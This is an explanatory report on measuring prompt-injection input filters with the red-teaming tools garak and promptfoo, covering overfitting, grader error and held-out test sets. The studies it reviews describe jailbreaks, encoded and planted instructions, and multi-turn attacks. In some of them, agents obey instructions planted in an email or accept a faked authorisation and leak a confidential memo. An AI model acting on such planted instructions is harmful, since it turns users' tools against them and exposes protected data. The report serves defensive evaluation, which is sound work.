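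Between them, the tools have four sources of novelty. Each deals with a different part of the overfitting that a home-made suite causes.

| Source | In garak | In promptfoo | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's attacks | Most fixed probes | Plugins that use published collections, jailbreak templates | Attack families the team never considered |
| Systematic rewording | Buffs, encoding probes | Encodings and other set transformations | Repairs that cover only one wording |
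| Generation from the application's purpose | Agent Breaker | Most other plugins | Gaps specific to the application |
| Revision from feedback | GOAT, atkgen | Strategies with an attacker model | Weaknesses that remain after each repair |

Using other people's attacks is the most direct way to address blind spots, which accounted for 33 of the 38 points lost in the earlier invented example. It also helps show whether a filter has learnt the team's own style, because outsiders use different stock phrases. However, the filter's makers may have trained it on the same prompts, as HiddenLayer warned of public datasets.

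Rewording an attack tests whether a repair covers the idea behind it or only the original wording. A team can do this with its own attacks in promptfoo, which has a plugin that accepts prompts from the user. Suppose a filter catches all 40 of a team's attacks but only 25 after they are paraphrased. The attacks still belong to the same families, so the loss can't come from families the team overlooked. The team should still read the 15 misses, because paraphrasing sometimes removes what made a message an attack. Encoding is a harsher test, and LlamaGuard did worst on it in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

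However, rewording attacks adds few new ideas. A developer who has never thought of planting instructions in a calendar invitation won't discover that risk by paraphrasing chat messages. Generating attacks from a description of the application's purpose might suggest it, if the description mentions that the application reads calendars. This method also produces attacks in the application's own vocabulary, which public collections are unlikely to contain. The vocabulary matters because a filter's results depend so much on the surrounding text.

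The attacks can still miss what the team overlooks, because its developers write the purpose description. If they forget that the application reads calendar invitations, the attacker model may not write attacks that use them. Agent Breaker reduces this problem a little by asking the agent to list its own tools. Because one model writes all the attacks, they may also share a style that a filter can learn, much as it can learn a developer's.

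Revising attacks based on feedback addresses the problem of reusing a test set. After each repair to the filter, an attacker model searches for attacks that still get through, so the test changes along with the filter. This is also closer to how a determined person behaves after being blocked.

The results need a different reading from a catch rate, because each goal gets several attempts. If every attempt has an independent chance q of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of k attempts does so is

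1 − (1 − q)^k

If attempts were independent, a filter that stops 90% of them (q = 0.1) would let through at least one of five 41% of the time, and at least one of ten 65% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker that learns from its failures should succeed more often than this. A team therefore can't measure a generalisation gap by subtracting a result from repeated attempts from the catch rate on its own suite. It needs fixed held-out attacks for that, and can use feedback-driven attacks to find out how much effort it takes to get past the filter.

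### Aiming a tool at the filter

Both tools normally judge the application's final answer. If an attack gets past the filter but the model refuses it, the tool records a successful defence, and the results don't show that the filter missed the attack. In this invented example, a team sends the same 200 attacks to two versions of an application that have the same filter but different models.

| | Cautious model | Less cautious model |
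|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the filter | 120 | 120 |
| Passed by the filter, refused by the model | 72 | 40 |
| Successful attacks | 8 | 40 |
| Attacks stopped, judging by the final answer | 96% | 80% |
| Filter's catch rate | 60% | 60% |

A team that looked only at final answers would think its filter catches 96% of attacks. It would learn otherwise when it switched to a less cautious model, or when an attacker found a way around the model's refusals. The team needs both figures, because final answers still show what users and attackers can get.

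The simplest way to get separate results for the filter and the model is to have the application record the filter's decision on every message, then run the tool as usual and compare its results with the record. The final answer alone often doesn't show whether the filter or the model refused, because a filter's stock refusal can look much like the model's.

A team can also connect the tool directly to the filter. In garak, the generator can be a web address or a Python function that returns the filter's decision. An early garak release added a connector for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for putting checks around a model. In promptfoo, a short script can return the filter's decision. These tests are fast and cheap because no model has to generate a reply.

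The standard graders won't work on a filter's decisions. The grader for PromptInject searches the reply for a certain phrase, which the words "pass" and "block" don't contain, so it would count every attack as a failure and give even a useless filter a perfect score. A grader that treats any reply without a refusal as a successful attack could count every attack as a success. promptfoo's grader would compare a one-word decision with the purpose of a healthcare assistant, which makes no sense. The team has to either supply a rule that counts an attack as successful if the filter passes it, or ignore the tool's grades and count the decisions itself.

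An even simpler method for fixed attacks is to save them, run them through the filter, and reuse the same set to compare two filters. This is possible because garak logs every prompt it sends, and promptfoo can generate its tests separately from running them. If the filter always gives the same text the same score, the team only needs to send each attack once.

Feedback-driven attacks are harder to use this way. If the attacker model learns only whether the filter blocked its message, it can "succeed" by removing everything harmful, since a harmless message should pass. The team must check that each message that gets through is still an attack, for example by sending it to the model without the filter and grading the reply. A refusal doesn't prove the message was harmless, because another model might have complied. Running the attacker against the whole application avoids counting harmless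 messages as successes, but a refusal then doesn't show whether the filter or the model stopped the attack. The team could give the attacker that information, but a real attacker often lacks it.

The tool must also send the attack in the form the filter will see in use. For an indirect injection, it should put the instruction inside a realistic email or tool response and send the filter the whole document. The kind of document made a large difference to Sentinel's results in Mozilla.ai's tests.

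Finally, a filter should let some of the tests through. garak's question about prime numbers is harmless, so blocking it is an error. promptfoo's request for another patient's results may contain no sign of an attack, and a filter that reads only the message can't determine whose results they are. The application's access controls should handle that request. A team that counts every test the filter lets through as a miss will underestimate the filter. If the team then tunes the filter to block such requests, the filter will start refusing patients who ask for their own results.

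## What have automated tools found that the designers' own attacks did not?

The most direct evidence comes from prompt-shield, Munirathinam's open-source filter. The attacks he wrote to test it were obvious, and garak supplied subtler ones that the filter's rules mostly missed. Evidence on other systems is weaker. Most researchers attacked a whole application, or a model with no filter in front of it. Few also measured how well the designers' own attacks worked, which is necessary to tell how much the new attacks added.

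### Attacks without the usual warning signs

Munirathinam tested prompt-shield on 8,276 attacks that he says he did not use to design or tune it. He got 5,968 from garak by running two groups of its probes against a dummy model and copying the prompts from the log. One group was PromptInject, and the other hides instructions in documents. Another 200 attacks came from Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in 2024. The remaining 2,108 came from InjecAgent, the set of instructions planted in tool responses that Fomin also used.

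He tested only the filter's hand-written patterns, switching off two newer detectors and the trained classifier, whose output varies from one machine to another. The patterns caught 55.2% of the garak attacks, 64.0% of those from Open-Prompt-Injection and 85.2% of those from InjecAgent. The results by kind of attack explain most of the difference between these rates.

| Kind of attack | Lowest catch rate | Highest catch rate | Average |
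|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of data | 95.8% | 100% | about 99% |
| Explicit override of instructions | 78.5% | 100% | about 92% |
| Subtle planted instructions | 11.7% | 75.4% | about 37% |
| Drawing out toxic language through an ordinary task | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An attempt to steal data usually contains something a pattern can match, such as an outside web address, and an explicit override usually contains a stock phrase. Subtle instructions are worded like ordinary requests. The application shouldn't obey them, because they come from a document and not from the user, but their wording doesn't show where they came from.

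Open-Prompt-Injection puts the same 40 combinations of text and planted instruction into five templates, two of which add an override phrase. Munirathinam's figures imply that the patterns caught all 80 attacks in those two templates but only 48 of the 120 in the other three. Since only the template varied, the patterns were mostly detecting the template.

In three of InjecAgent's four files, the attacks use an override phrase, try to steal data, or both. The patterns caught only 38.8% of the attacks in the fourth file. If the files are about the same size, that file accounts for nearly all of the 312 attacks that the patterns missed. The overall catch rate of 85.2% therefore depends as much on how InjecAgent's attacks are divided among these types as on the filter.

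The patterns had their lowest catch rates on subtle instructions when the attacks came from garak. They caught between 12% and 32% of the instructions garak hid among short factual passages, depending on the probe. garak also supplied the attempts to draw out toxic language, which Munirathinam considers a job for a check on the model's output. Those attempts are still included in the 5,968 attacks, so the overall catch rate of 55.2% somewhat understates how the patterns did on the attacks they were meant to catch. That figure is also less precise than the large number of attacks suggests, because the attacks are variations on a few ideas.

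Munirathinam concludes that input filters of any kind catch at most 35–45% of subtle planted instructions. But his rate for garak's factual passages is below that range, and he doesn't explain one rate of 75.4% in his results. He also tested only pattern-based filters, and other kinds can do better, as Fomin's main probe did on InjecAgent.

### Comparing garak with the author's own attacks

Munirathinam had also written his own test set of 30 documents with planted attacks and 50 harmless ones. The attacks came in five styles that he calls "egregious", including commands in capital letters and requests for an administrator's password. None resembles the quiet requests that garak hid among facts, so the set could not have revealed that weakness.

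The patterns caught 24 of his 30 attacks (80%), compared with 55.2% of garak's. He built his set to test the newer detectors, not to write the patterns, so this difference isn't a generalisation gap in the sense used here. He gives no score for the patterns on the attacks that inspired them. With only 30 attacks, the 80% could be off by ten points or more. The patterns did slightly better on InjecAgent than on his own set, so attacks from outside aren't always harder to catch.

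Two public collections gave even more extreme results, so a team's measured catch rate would have depended on which one it used. The patterns caught 978 of 1,000 attacks (98%) from LLMail-Inject, most of which tell the model outright to disregard its instructions. They caught one of the 60 attacks (2%) in deepset's test set, where most are paraphrased.

One of the newer detectors is meant to catch paraphrased attacks. It compares a message with 187 known attack phrases, counting synonyms as near matches and allowing extra words in between. Adding it to the patterns raised the number of deepset attacks caught from 1 to 14. The number of harmless NotInject sentences flagged also rose, from 3 to 13 out of 339, partly because a polite request to see some instructions can resemble an attempt to extract a system prompt.

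### The combined filter on old and new documents

The other newer detector looks for changes in writing style. It divides a document into overlapping stretches of fifty tokens and measures nine features of each, such as average sentence length and the share of capital letters. An attacker who plants an instruction in someone else's email is a second author, so a sharp change in these features between neighbouring stretches may reveal the instruction.

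This detector's F1 fell from 1.000 on Munirathinam's own documents to 0.000 on fifty new ones. The two figures are not quite comparable, because he ran the detector together with the patterns on the first set and alone on the second. The patterns by themselves had caught 24 of the 30 attacks in the first set, so it is certain only that the detector caught the other six. It caught none of the 30 attacks in the new documents.

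A fairer comparison uses the patterns and both newer detectors together, because Munirathinam reports that combination on both sets.

| | His own set | New documents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 30 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 0 of 50 | 2 of 20 |

The catch rate fell 27 points, from 100% to 73%. He acknowledges that he built the first set knowing what the newer detectors measure, which makes it much like a suite that a team has tuned against. With 30 attacks in each set, the true drop could be from about 10 to 44 points, and even that range is too narrow because the new attacks come from only eight templates.

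The combined filter caught every new attack that tried to steal data, change the model's role or misuse a tool. It caught three of the six that tried to override instructions and one of the six that asked for the system prompt. The attacks in those two groups are the most similar to requests an operator might legitimately make. The writing-style detector probably caused both of the combined filter's false alarms, since it flagged two harmless documents when it ran alone. Munirathinam traces the detector's false alarms to wiki pages where a list is followed by ordinary prose.

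The filter was not tuned on the new documents, but Munirathinam made them too. He also wrote every planted instruction in the tone of the document around it. A detector that looks for changes of tone was bound to do badly on these, so its score of zero shows that such attacks get past it, but not that they are common. The garak attacks don't have this problem because other people wrote them.

Munirathinam is an independent researcher testing his own filter, and the study doesn't appear to have been peer reviewed. He has published the code for each test, so others can rerun the tests. The results are also unflattering to his product, which makes exaggeration unlikely. Combining his figures requires more caution, because the garak results are for the patterns alone and the 73% is for a fuller version of the filter. Neither is for prompt-shield in its default setup, which includes the trained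 classifier.

### Scans of a protected application

NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* describes using garak on a sample chatbot built with NeMo Guardrails and running on a version of GPT-3.5. The scan began with the model alone. NVIDIA then added general instructions in the prompt, rules for refusing unwanted topics and, last, a check in which a language model judges each incoming message and each reply. For four of the twelve groups of probes, the table gives the share of attacks that failed.

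| Attacks | Model alone | With instructions | With topic rules added | With message and reply checks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that assign a persona | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| Attacks based on Riley Goodside's work | 32.2% | 32.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Encoded instructions | 90.3% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Requests for malicious code | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |

With all the protections on, the bot resisted every attack in nine of the twelve groups, but almost half of the persona jailbreaks still worked. A team that tested only encoded text and requests for malicious code would have seen the bot resist every attack. NVIDIA had published the figures by June 2024, and internet users had already been sharing persona jailbreaks for some time.

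The last layer seems to have made the bot slightly worse at resisting persona jailbreaks, which is odd for a check that can only block things. NVIDIA doesn't explain the result. The model's replies vary from run to run, which may account for some of the difference, or garak's grader may have misclassified some of the refusals.

A proposed revision of NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* repeats the tests with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. With every protection on, the bot resisted all the attacks in 14 of 16 groups, now including the persona jailbreaks. It resisted only 11% in a group named after TAP, a method in which an attacker model tries many versions of a jailbreak and develops the promising ones. NVIDIA doesn't say whether garak ran that search afresh or sent prompts saved from an earlier one. The bot also resisted only 47% of the probes that try to draw it into particular topics, which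 are more a matter for the topic rules than for an input filter.

Some of the newer figures are hard to believe. The model resisted 100% of PromptInject attacks on its own, only 10% with general instructions, and 100% again with the topic rules. This may be because some runs returned empty or faulty replies, which garak's grader for PromptInject would count as successful defences. Until someone checks the logs, the comparison between configurations in this scan deserves little weight.

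Both scans tested the whole application, so the results don't show how many attacks the input filter caught. NVIDIA did not score the bot on attacks written by its designers. It also did not test whether the protections block legitimate requests, so a bot that refused everything would have scored nearly perfectly.

### promptfoo's attacks on two agents

No one appears to have published an experiment that tests an input filter with both promptfoo and the designers' own attacks. The closest evidence comes from *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated red-teaming tools with 10 real open-source agent applications and 46 scenarios. Each scenario has an action that the attacker must make the agent take. A separate program checks the application's records to see whether the agent took it, because an agent can claim to have leaked a secret without doing so.

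So far they have reported two preliminary runs with promptfoo. Both used the Crescendo strategy, and neither application had an input filter under test.

The first target was Letta Code, a coding agent that answers requests posted by a project's collaborators. promptfoo's attacker model had ten messages to obtain a secret key. It began by presenting its request for the key as routine troubleshooting, and the agent refused. Later, the agent agreed to use the key in a connection test and reported that the connection had failed. The attacker model then cited that failure as a reason to see more of the test request, which would have exposed the key. The agent refused again, and a check of all ten replies found no leak.

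The second attack, on Clawith, succeeded. Clawith is a platform on which several agents work for one company. An ordinary employee could talk to one agent, which could contact a second agent that held a confidential memo about a merger. promptfoo could send up to five messages. The first agent initially refused because the memo was for management only, and asked for proof of authorisation. In the fourth message, the attacker model claimed to have approval, and the agent accepted this without checking. After the fifth, the first agent requested the figures from the second and posted all three protected details in the group chat.

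A developer who tests agents one at a time could easily overlook this route, because the second agent released the memo to another agent it was allowed to talk to. The attack also depended on the agent's replies, because the agent told the attacker what kind of proof it required and the attacker then faked it.

promptfoo did not discover the weakness unaided, however. Zhou and colleagues had already identified the connection between the agents as a risk and given promptfoo the goal of exploiting it. What promptfoo added was a sequence of messages that worked. One success and one failure can't give a success rate, and the two runs differed in the application, the agent's model and the number of messages allowed. Zhou and colleagues also point out that when a tool finds nothing, the agent may have resisted well or the tool may have attacked badly.

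### Strategies that human testers had not reported

OpenAI has made the strongest claim that automation can find new kinds of attack. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model built to test Atlas by attacking it. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to make the attacker better at planting instructions in what the agent reads.

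Before committing to an attack, the attacker can test a draft in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tests it again, several times if necessary. The record is far more useful than a pass or fail result because it may show where the agent began treating the draft as suspicious.

In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says the attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated work produced simple failures, such as making a model print a certain phrase.

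OpenAI also says the automated attacker used strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in reports from outsiders. That is close to the claim a filter team would want to test, but OpenAI doesn't say how many new strategies it found, how different they were from known ones, how often they worked, or what the human testers found that the automated attacker missed. In response to the findings, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it.

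OpenAI attacked the browser agent, not an input filter, and published no score for the agent on the attacks its human testers had already written. A small team also can't expect the same results from garak or promptfoo, because OpenAI trained its attacker specifically for this target and gave it access to the agent's private reasoning. A team using a commercial model has neither advantage.

### New attacks written by people

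One experiment did compare old attacks with new ones, but people wrote the new ones. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results in January 2025 as *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The tests used AgentDojo, which simulates an AI agent working with everyday tools. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had done well against AgentDojo's standard attacks.

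CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute held a red-teaming exercise to develop attacks against this particular model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on the rest. On the test tasks, the strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the three other simulated settings, which the red team had not used to develop them.

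The target here was an agent with no separate input filter, and CAISI scored the existing suite for comparison. The result supports the main worry about home-made suites, since the system resisted 89% of attempts with the best known attack but only 19% with a new one. The 70-point rise in attack success is a poor estimate for filters, partly because the red team designed its attacks for this model, while garak uses the same fixed probes on every target. CAISI also compared only the strongest attack from each group, while a catch rate averages over a set of attacks that includes weak ones.

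CAISI also added three attack goals that the original suite did not cover: running a malicious program, copying a user's files in bulk, and sending personalised scam emails to everyone the user was due to meet. It often got the agent to carry them out. Security researchers built AgentDojo, so even specialists leave gaps that another group can fill in a few days.

Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across a set of five malicious tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have worked. The 80% rate therefore implies that attacks for some of the tasks hardly ever worked, however often the attacker tried.

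### Automated attackers compared with human ones

CAISI's result raises the possibility that having someone else write the attacks is what matters, and that automation is only a convenient way to get them. Comparisons of human and automated attackers are relevant here, though none used both an input filter and a designers' suite.

The largest study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a website where people try to break language-model systems set up as puzzles. Across 30 challenges, automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Automation did especially well on challenges that reward systematic exploration or pattern matching.

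Only 5.2% of the users, about 87 people, automated their attacks. They chose to do so, and people who can write a program to attack a model are probably more skilled than average. They may also have saved automation for the challenges where it was likely to help. The 22-point difference therefore reflects who used automation and on which challenges, as well as the effect of automation itself. A fairer test would assign the same people at random to work with or without automation. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, which offers an automated red-teaming service.

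The success rates also don't show whether the two groups found different weaknesses, which matters more to a filter team. If automated attackers break the same systems in the same ways but more reliably, they save labour but don't reveal weaknesses the team has missed. OpenAI's is the only one of these accounts to claim that automation found new kinds of attack, and it gives no numbers.

People still have to decide what a tool has found. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers automation useful when an exercise has a clear scope, but says that what counts as a failure is often subjective. At a red-teaming event called GRT 2, a team of judges spent a whole weekend assessing the submitted reports by hand. Input filters are easier to assess because it is always clear whether they blocked a message or let it pass. But someone still has to judge whether the message was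 an attack, and reasonable people are most likely to disagree about the subtle instructions that prompt-shield missed.

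## Where do the tools fall short, and can a filter be fitted to them too?

A team can overfit a filter to garak or promptfoo just as it can to its own attacks. The test suite is then larger, but good results on it still don't show that the filter will stop attacks outside it.

### Fitting a filter to a public tool

Suppose a team runs garak, finds 300 attacks that its filter let through, and stores them as examples for a similarity check. The filter then catches all 300 on the next run. Most garak probes send the same prompts each time, so this result predicts how the filter will handle new attacks as poorly as a perfect score on the team's own suite does. Munirathinam took almost 6,000 attacks from garak's log to test his filter, and a developer could just as easily train a filter on that log. Derczynski and colleagues warned in 2024 that well-protected models may already detect some or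 all of garak's ready-made prompts.

No published audit appears to have found garak's prompts in a filter's training data, but researchers have found overlap with other public attacks. BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu searched PIGuard's training data and found 65 of the training half's 75 text attacks and 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails, but none of the test-half attacks. PIGuard still caught 95.1% of the test-half attacks (at a 1% false positive rate), compared with 97.9% when Liu included both halves.

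Training on the exact attacks therefore made little difference. PIGuard seems to have benefited instead from training on the same kinds of email and table, with attacks from the same source inserted in the same way. A second comparison supports this. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in the tool outputs of a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing instructions it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. With so few instructions, the second figure is rough.

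A search for exact copies can therefore find nothing even when a test is too close to the training data. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports such a search for a filter called Tri-Guard, and no run of ten or more words appeared in both the test material and the training data. That rules out copying, but PIGuard would have passed the same check on BIPIA's test-half attacks.

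Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a filter for Russian and English in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. It missed only 4 of 4,417 Russian injection attacks. They disclose that at least 27.1% of those attacks overlap with its training data, but excluding them would hardly change the score, since the filter caught over 99.8% of the rest. It caught 88% of the same attacks in English. The filter's training favoured Russian, which may account for some of the difference. Their overlap search could not detect a training text that reappeared in another language.

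Researchers can also blame overlap for a failure that has another cause. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen examples. It concludes that the filter had memorised its training data, but the unseen examples test for harmful content, which ProtectAI did not build the filter to detect.

### Private and renewed test sets

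One response is to keep the test inputs secret. Lakera, a company that sells an input filter, built PINT (the Prompt Injection Test) from 3,007 English inputs, including attacks from public collections and its own database, harmless messages that resemble attacks, ordinary chats and long documents. Lakera publishes the code for running the test but withholds the inputs to prevent overfitting, and promises never to train its own filter directly on them. Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* claims that overfitting has made every public benchmark in the field uninformative, and adds that Lakera can issue new versions of PINT if filters overfit to it too.

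Some of PINT's attacks come from public datasets, so it is only partly new to the filters it tests. Its owner, Lakera, also competes with the other companies whose filters it scores. Lakera has promised not to train on the inputs, but the promise doesn't cover adjusting a filter after seeing which inputs it missed, which would also inflate the score. Because the inputs are secret, outside developers can't read the attacks their filter missed.

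Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 attacks before development and ran them only once, after finishing the filter, so they could not tune the filter to that test. However, their own team assembled the attacks, so the set may share the team's blind spots. A third option is to keep replacing the test. Young cites LiveBench, a general benchmark for language models that adds questions from recent sources every month. promptfoo similarly writes new attacks for each application, although a filter could still learn the style of the model that writes them.

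### Graders make mistakes

When a tool tests a whole application, its results also depend on the grader. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) compared garak with three similar tools: Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval. They ran about 5,000 attack prompts against four models (Command-R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o), labelled over 1,000 of the replies by hand, and checked the graders' verdicts against those labels.

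All four tools made frequent mistakes. garak had the largest margin of error, at 26% for one group of attacks on Command-R, which Brokman and colleagues equate with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. One garak grader searched for a persona's name followed by a colon, and missed a successful jailbreak because the model had left out the colon. A Giskard grader treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model was offering to write unethical content. Graders built on language models made different mistakes. One marked a whole reply as safe when it began with a refusal but went on to give the harmful answer.

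PyRIT and Giskard, which rely more on language models as graders, were the most reliable, but their lead may be smaller than it looks. Some of the published margins are as low as 0.01%, which is too small to measure with about 1,000 labels, so they may be fractions printed as percentages. If so, PyRIT's average margin would rise from about 8% to 12% and Giskard's from 9% to 11%, compared with 15% for garak.

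These figures describe the tools as they were in 2024, when garak was at version 0.9. Its developers now test many of its graders on labelled replies. They rate a grader "excellent" if its F1 is above 0.8, according to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, so a grader that misses almost a fifth of successful attacks can still qualify. Some graders have no rating yet, and language models supplied some of the labels. When garak has error rates for a grader, it accounts for them in the confidence interval around the success rate. Otherwise it calculates the interval as if the grader were perfect.

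Recent papers suggest that the problem remains. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) finds that a scanner's reported success rate depends on which grader it uses, and proposes checking the grader's verdicts and correcting the rate accordingly.

### How grader errors distort a result

Suppose a tool sends 1,000 attacks to an application. Its grader correctly flags 70% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the failed ones as successes. The table shows what the tool would report for three made-up values of the true success rate.

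| True success rate | Successes recognised | Failures marked as successes | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 25 | 37.5% |
| 10% | 70 | 45 | 11.5% |
| 2% | 14 | 49 | 6.3% |

The grader makes a weak application look safer than it is and a strong one look more dangerous. When the true success rate is 10%, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, but 45 of the 115 reported successes are false and the tool has missed 30 real ones. If the team improved its defences enough to reduce the true rate to 2%, the reported rate would fall by less than half.

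A team that knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. Let θ be the true success rate, p the reported rate, q₁ the share of successful attacks the grader recognises, and q₀ the share of failed attacks it correctly marks as failures. Then

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the last row, this is (0.063 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.013 / 0.65 = 2%. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how it applies to language-model graders.

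The correction is sensitive to small errors in q₀. A reported rate of 6.3% would mean that 3.5% of attacks succeeded if the grader's true q₀ were 0.96, but only 0.5% if it were 0.94. To know q₀ to within one percentage point, the team would have to label about 1,800 failed attacks by hand. A weak grader also widens the margin of error, because the formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of that number. At 0.65, as in the example, the margin of error is about 1.5 times as wide as with a perfect grader, and at 0.2 it would be five times as wide.

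Repeated attempts produce more false successes. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works has a 40% chance of at least one "success" in ten tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that correcting for such errors significantly lowered the reported success rates of several attack methods. In one comparison, the method that had looked strongest turned out to be the weakest. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

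Sometimes a team can tell whether an attack worked without having to judge the reply. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing AI agents, suggests putting a unique string in the agent's instructions, so that if the string appears in a reply, the instructions have leaked. Testing the filter alone also requires little judgement, because the filter's decision is recorded. For other tests, Strands Agents advises reading the transcript of every reported success to rule out false ones. The team will find successes the grader missed only if it also reads a sample of the attacks marked as failures.

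Even with a perfect grader, two success rates may not be comparable. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* points out that researchers define attempts and successes differently and use different prompts, which can move the rate by 50 points or more. *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* argues that many claims about which system is safer rest on such comparisons.

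### Thousands of prompts, few ideas

A large number of attacks doesn't guarantee wide coverage. In the 2024 comparison, 2,852 of garak's 3,947 prompts (72%) belonged to a group meant mostly to draw out biased or offensive text, and such prompts are of little use for testing a filter against prompt injection. According to the graders, 11% of these attacks worked on GPT-4o, compared with 50% to 65% in the other three groups. Because the first group is so large, the overall success rate is 24% if every prompt counts equally but 45% if every group does.

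The same is true of research datasets. Liu tested filters on 432 tool outputs containing AgentDojo attacks, but all 432 came from three templates. HiddenLayer describes a public collection of about 327,000 texts, half of them injections, that uses a fairly limited range of techniques. Another, with 535,000 texts, is a repackaged version of HackAPrompt, so a team that ran both would send many of the same attacks twice.

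Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information such a set contains. If n attacks fall into families of m each, and ρ is the correlation between a filter's results on two attacks from the same family, the set is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attacks. Take 4,000 prompts made from 40 ideas, with 100 versions of each. At ρ = 0.5, they are worth about 79 independent attacks. Even that number only describes how precisely the team has measured its catch rate on those 40 ideas. It has no bearing on ideas that are missing from the set.

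Promptfoo and garak's newer probes can use a language model to write attacks that nobody has published. But a single model may reuse the same few pretexts or avoid certain subjects, and there seems to be no published measurement of how varied either tool's attacks are. Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart* also warns that the toolkit's default model can decline to play the attacker. The run then records an error, and a team that counted those errors as successful defences would overrate its application.

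Running the tool with a second attacker model is an easy way to get more varied attacks. The team should also sort the attacks into families and report a catch rate for each, because the overall rate can be high when the filter does well on one large family but poorly on the others.

### Risks particular to the application

An online shop's assistant may be allowed to refund £50 but not £500. A message that talks it into the larger refund might contain nothing that a general collection of attacks would include. HiddenLayer argues that the attacks most harmful to a particular system will be more specific to it, and harder to tell from ordinary traffic, than anything in a public dataset. HiddenLayer sells this kind of testing, but readers don't have to take its word for this, because whoever compiles a public dataset can't know a shop's refund limit.

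Even within indirect injection, attackers have different goals, and a filter may handle one goal well and another badly. All the AgentDojo attacks in Liu's study try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. The Horizon-Labs filter did best on them, catching 82%. BIPIA also has attacks that only try to make the model do an unrelated, harmless task. Apart from PIGuard, which had trained on BIPIA inputs, the best filter caught 39% of these, and no other filter or judge caught more than 20%. A team that tested Horizon-Labs only on AgentDojo would miss this drop. It wouldn't matter for some applications, but in one that summarises documents, a planted instruction that replaces the summary with something else causes a real failure.

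A team's own attacks are most useful here, since its developers know the refund limit and which records must stay private. promptfoo can generate attacks on a rule that the user states, but someone has to think of the rule first. Strands Agents' *Writing custom cases* recommends writing tests by hand for risks like these, such as a tool that must never run with certain inputs, and suggests combining those tests with generated attacks. The team should report the filter's scores on handwritten and generated attacks separately, because it will probably tune the filter against its own attacks.

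### Persistent attackers

A person whose attack fails can study the refusal and try something else, which a fixed attack can't do. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in October 2025 that defences that had seemed strong against fixed attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them. Liu therefore treats the catch rates in the study as upper bounds.

Both tools partly address this with feedback-driven attacks, but a probe that stops after a few turns covers far less than a strongly motivated attacker could try over weeks. A team that runs only the fixed attacks won't have tested for this at all.

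A tool's overall rate of unsafe replies can also hide how much an attacker gains by resending a prompt. Suppose garak sends 100 prompts to each of two chatbots and requests ten replies to each prompt. Both chatbots give 100 unsafe replies out of 1,000, or 10%. In the first, ten prompts work every time and the rest never do, while in the second, every prompt works once in ten tries. An attacker who picks one prompt and sends it ten times would get an unsafe reply from the first chatbot 10% of the time and from the second every time. According to garak's documentation, the overall rate understates the risk because an attacker doesn't need the target to fail most of the time. For this reason, garak now offers a second measure, hit@k. The measure is less useful for a filter tested alone, which usually makes the same decision each time it receives the same text.

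### What a clean run shows

Strands Agents describes a run with no successful attacks as "evidence, not proof", because it covers only the attacks and strategies the team chose, as judged by one grader. The evidence is much weaker if the grader misses many successful attacks. Suppose a tool sends 200 independent attacks to an application and reports no successes. If the grader never misses a success, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of such attacks succeed. If the grader recognises only one success in five, that limit rises to about 7%.

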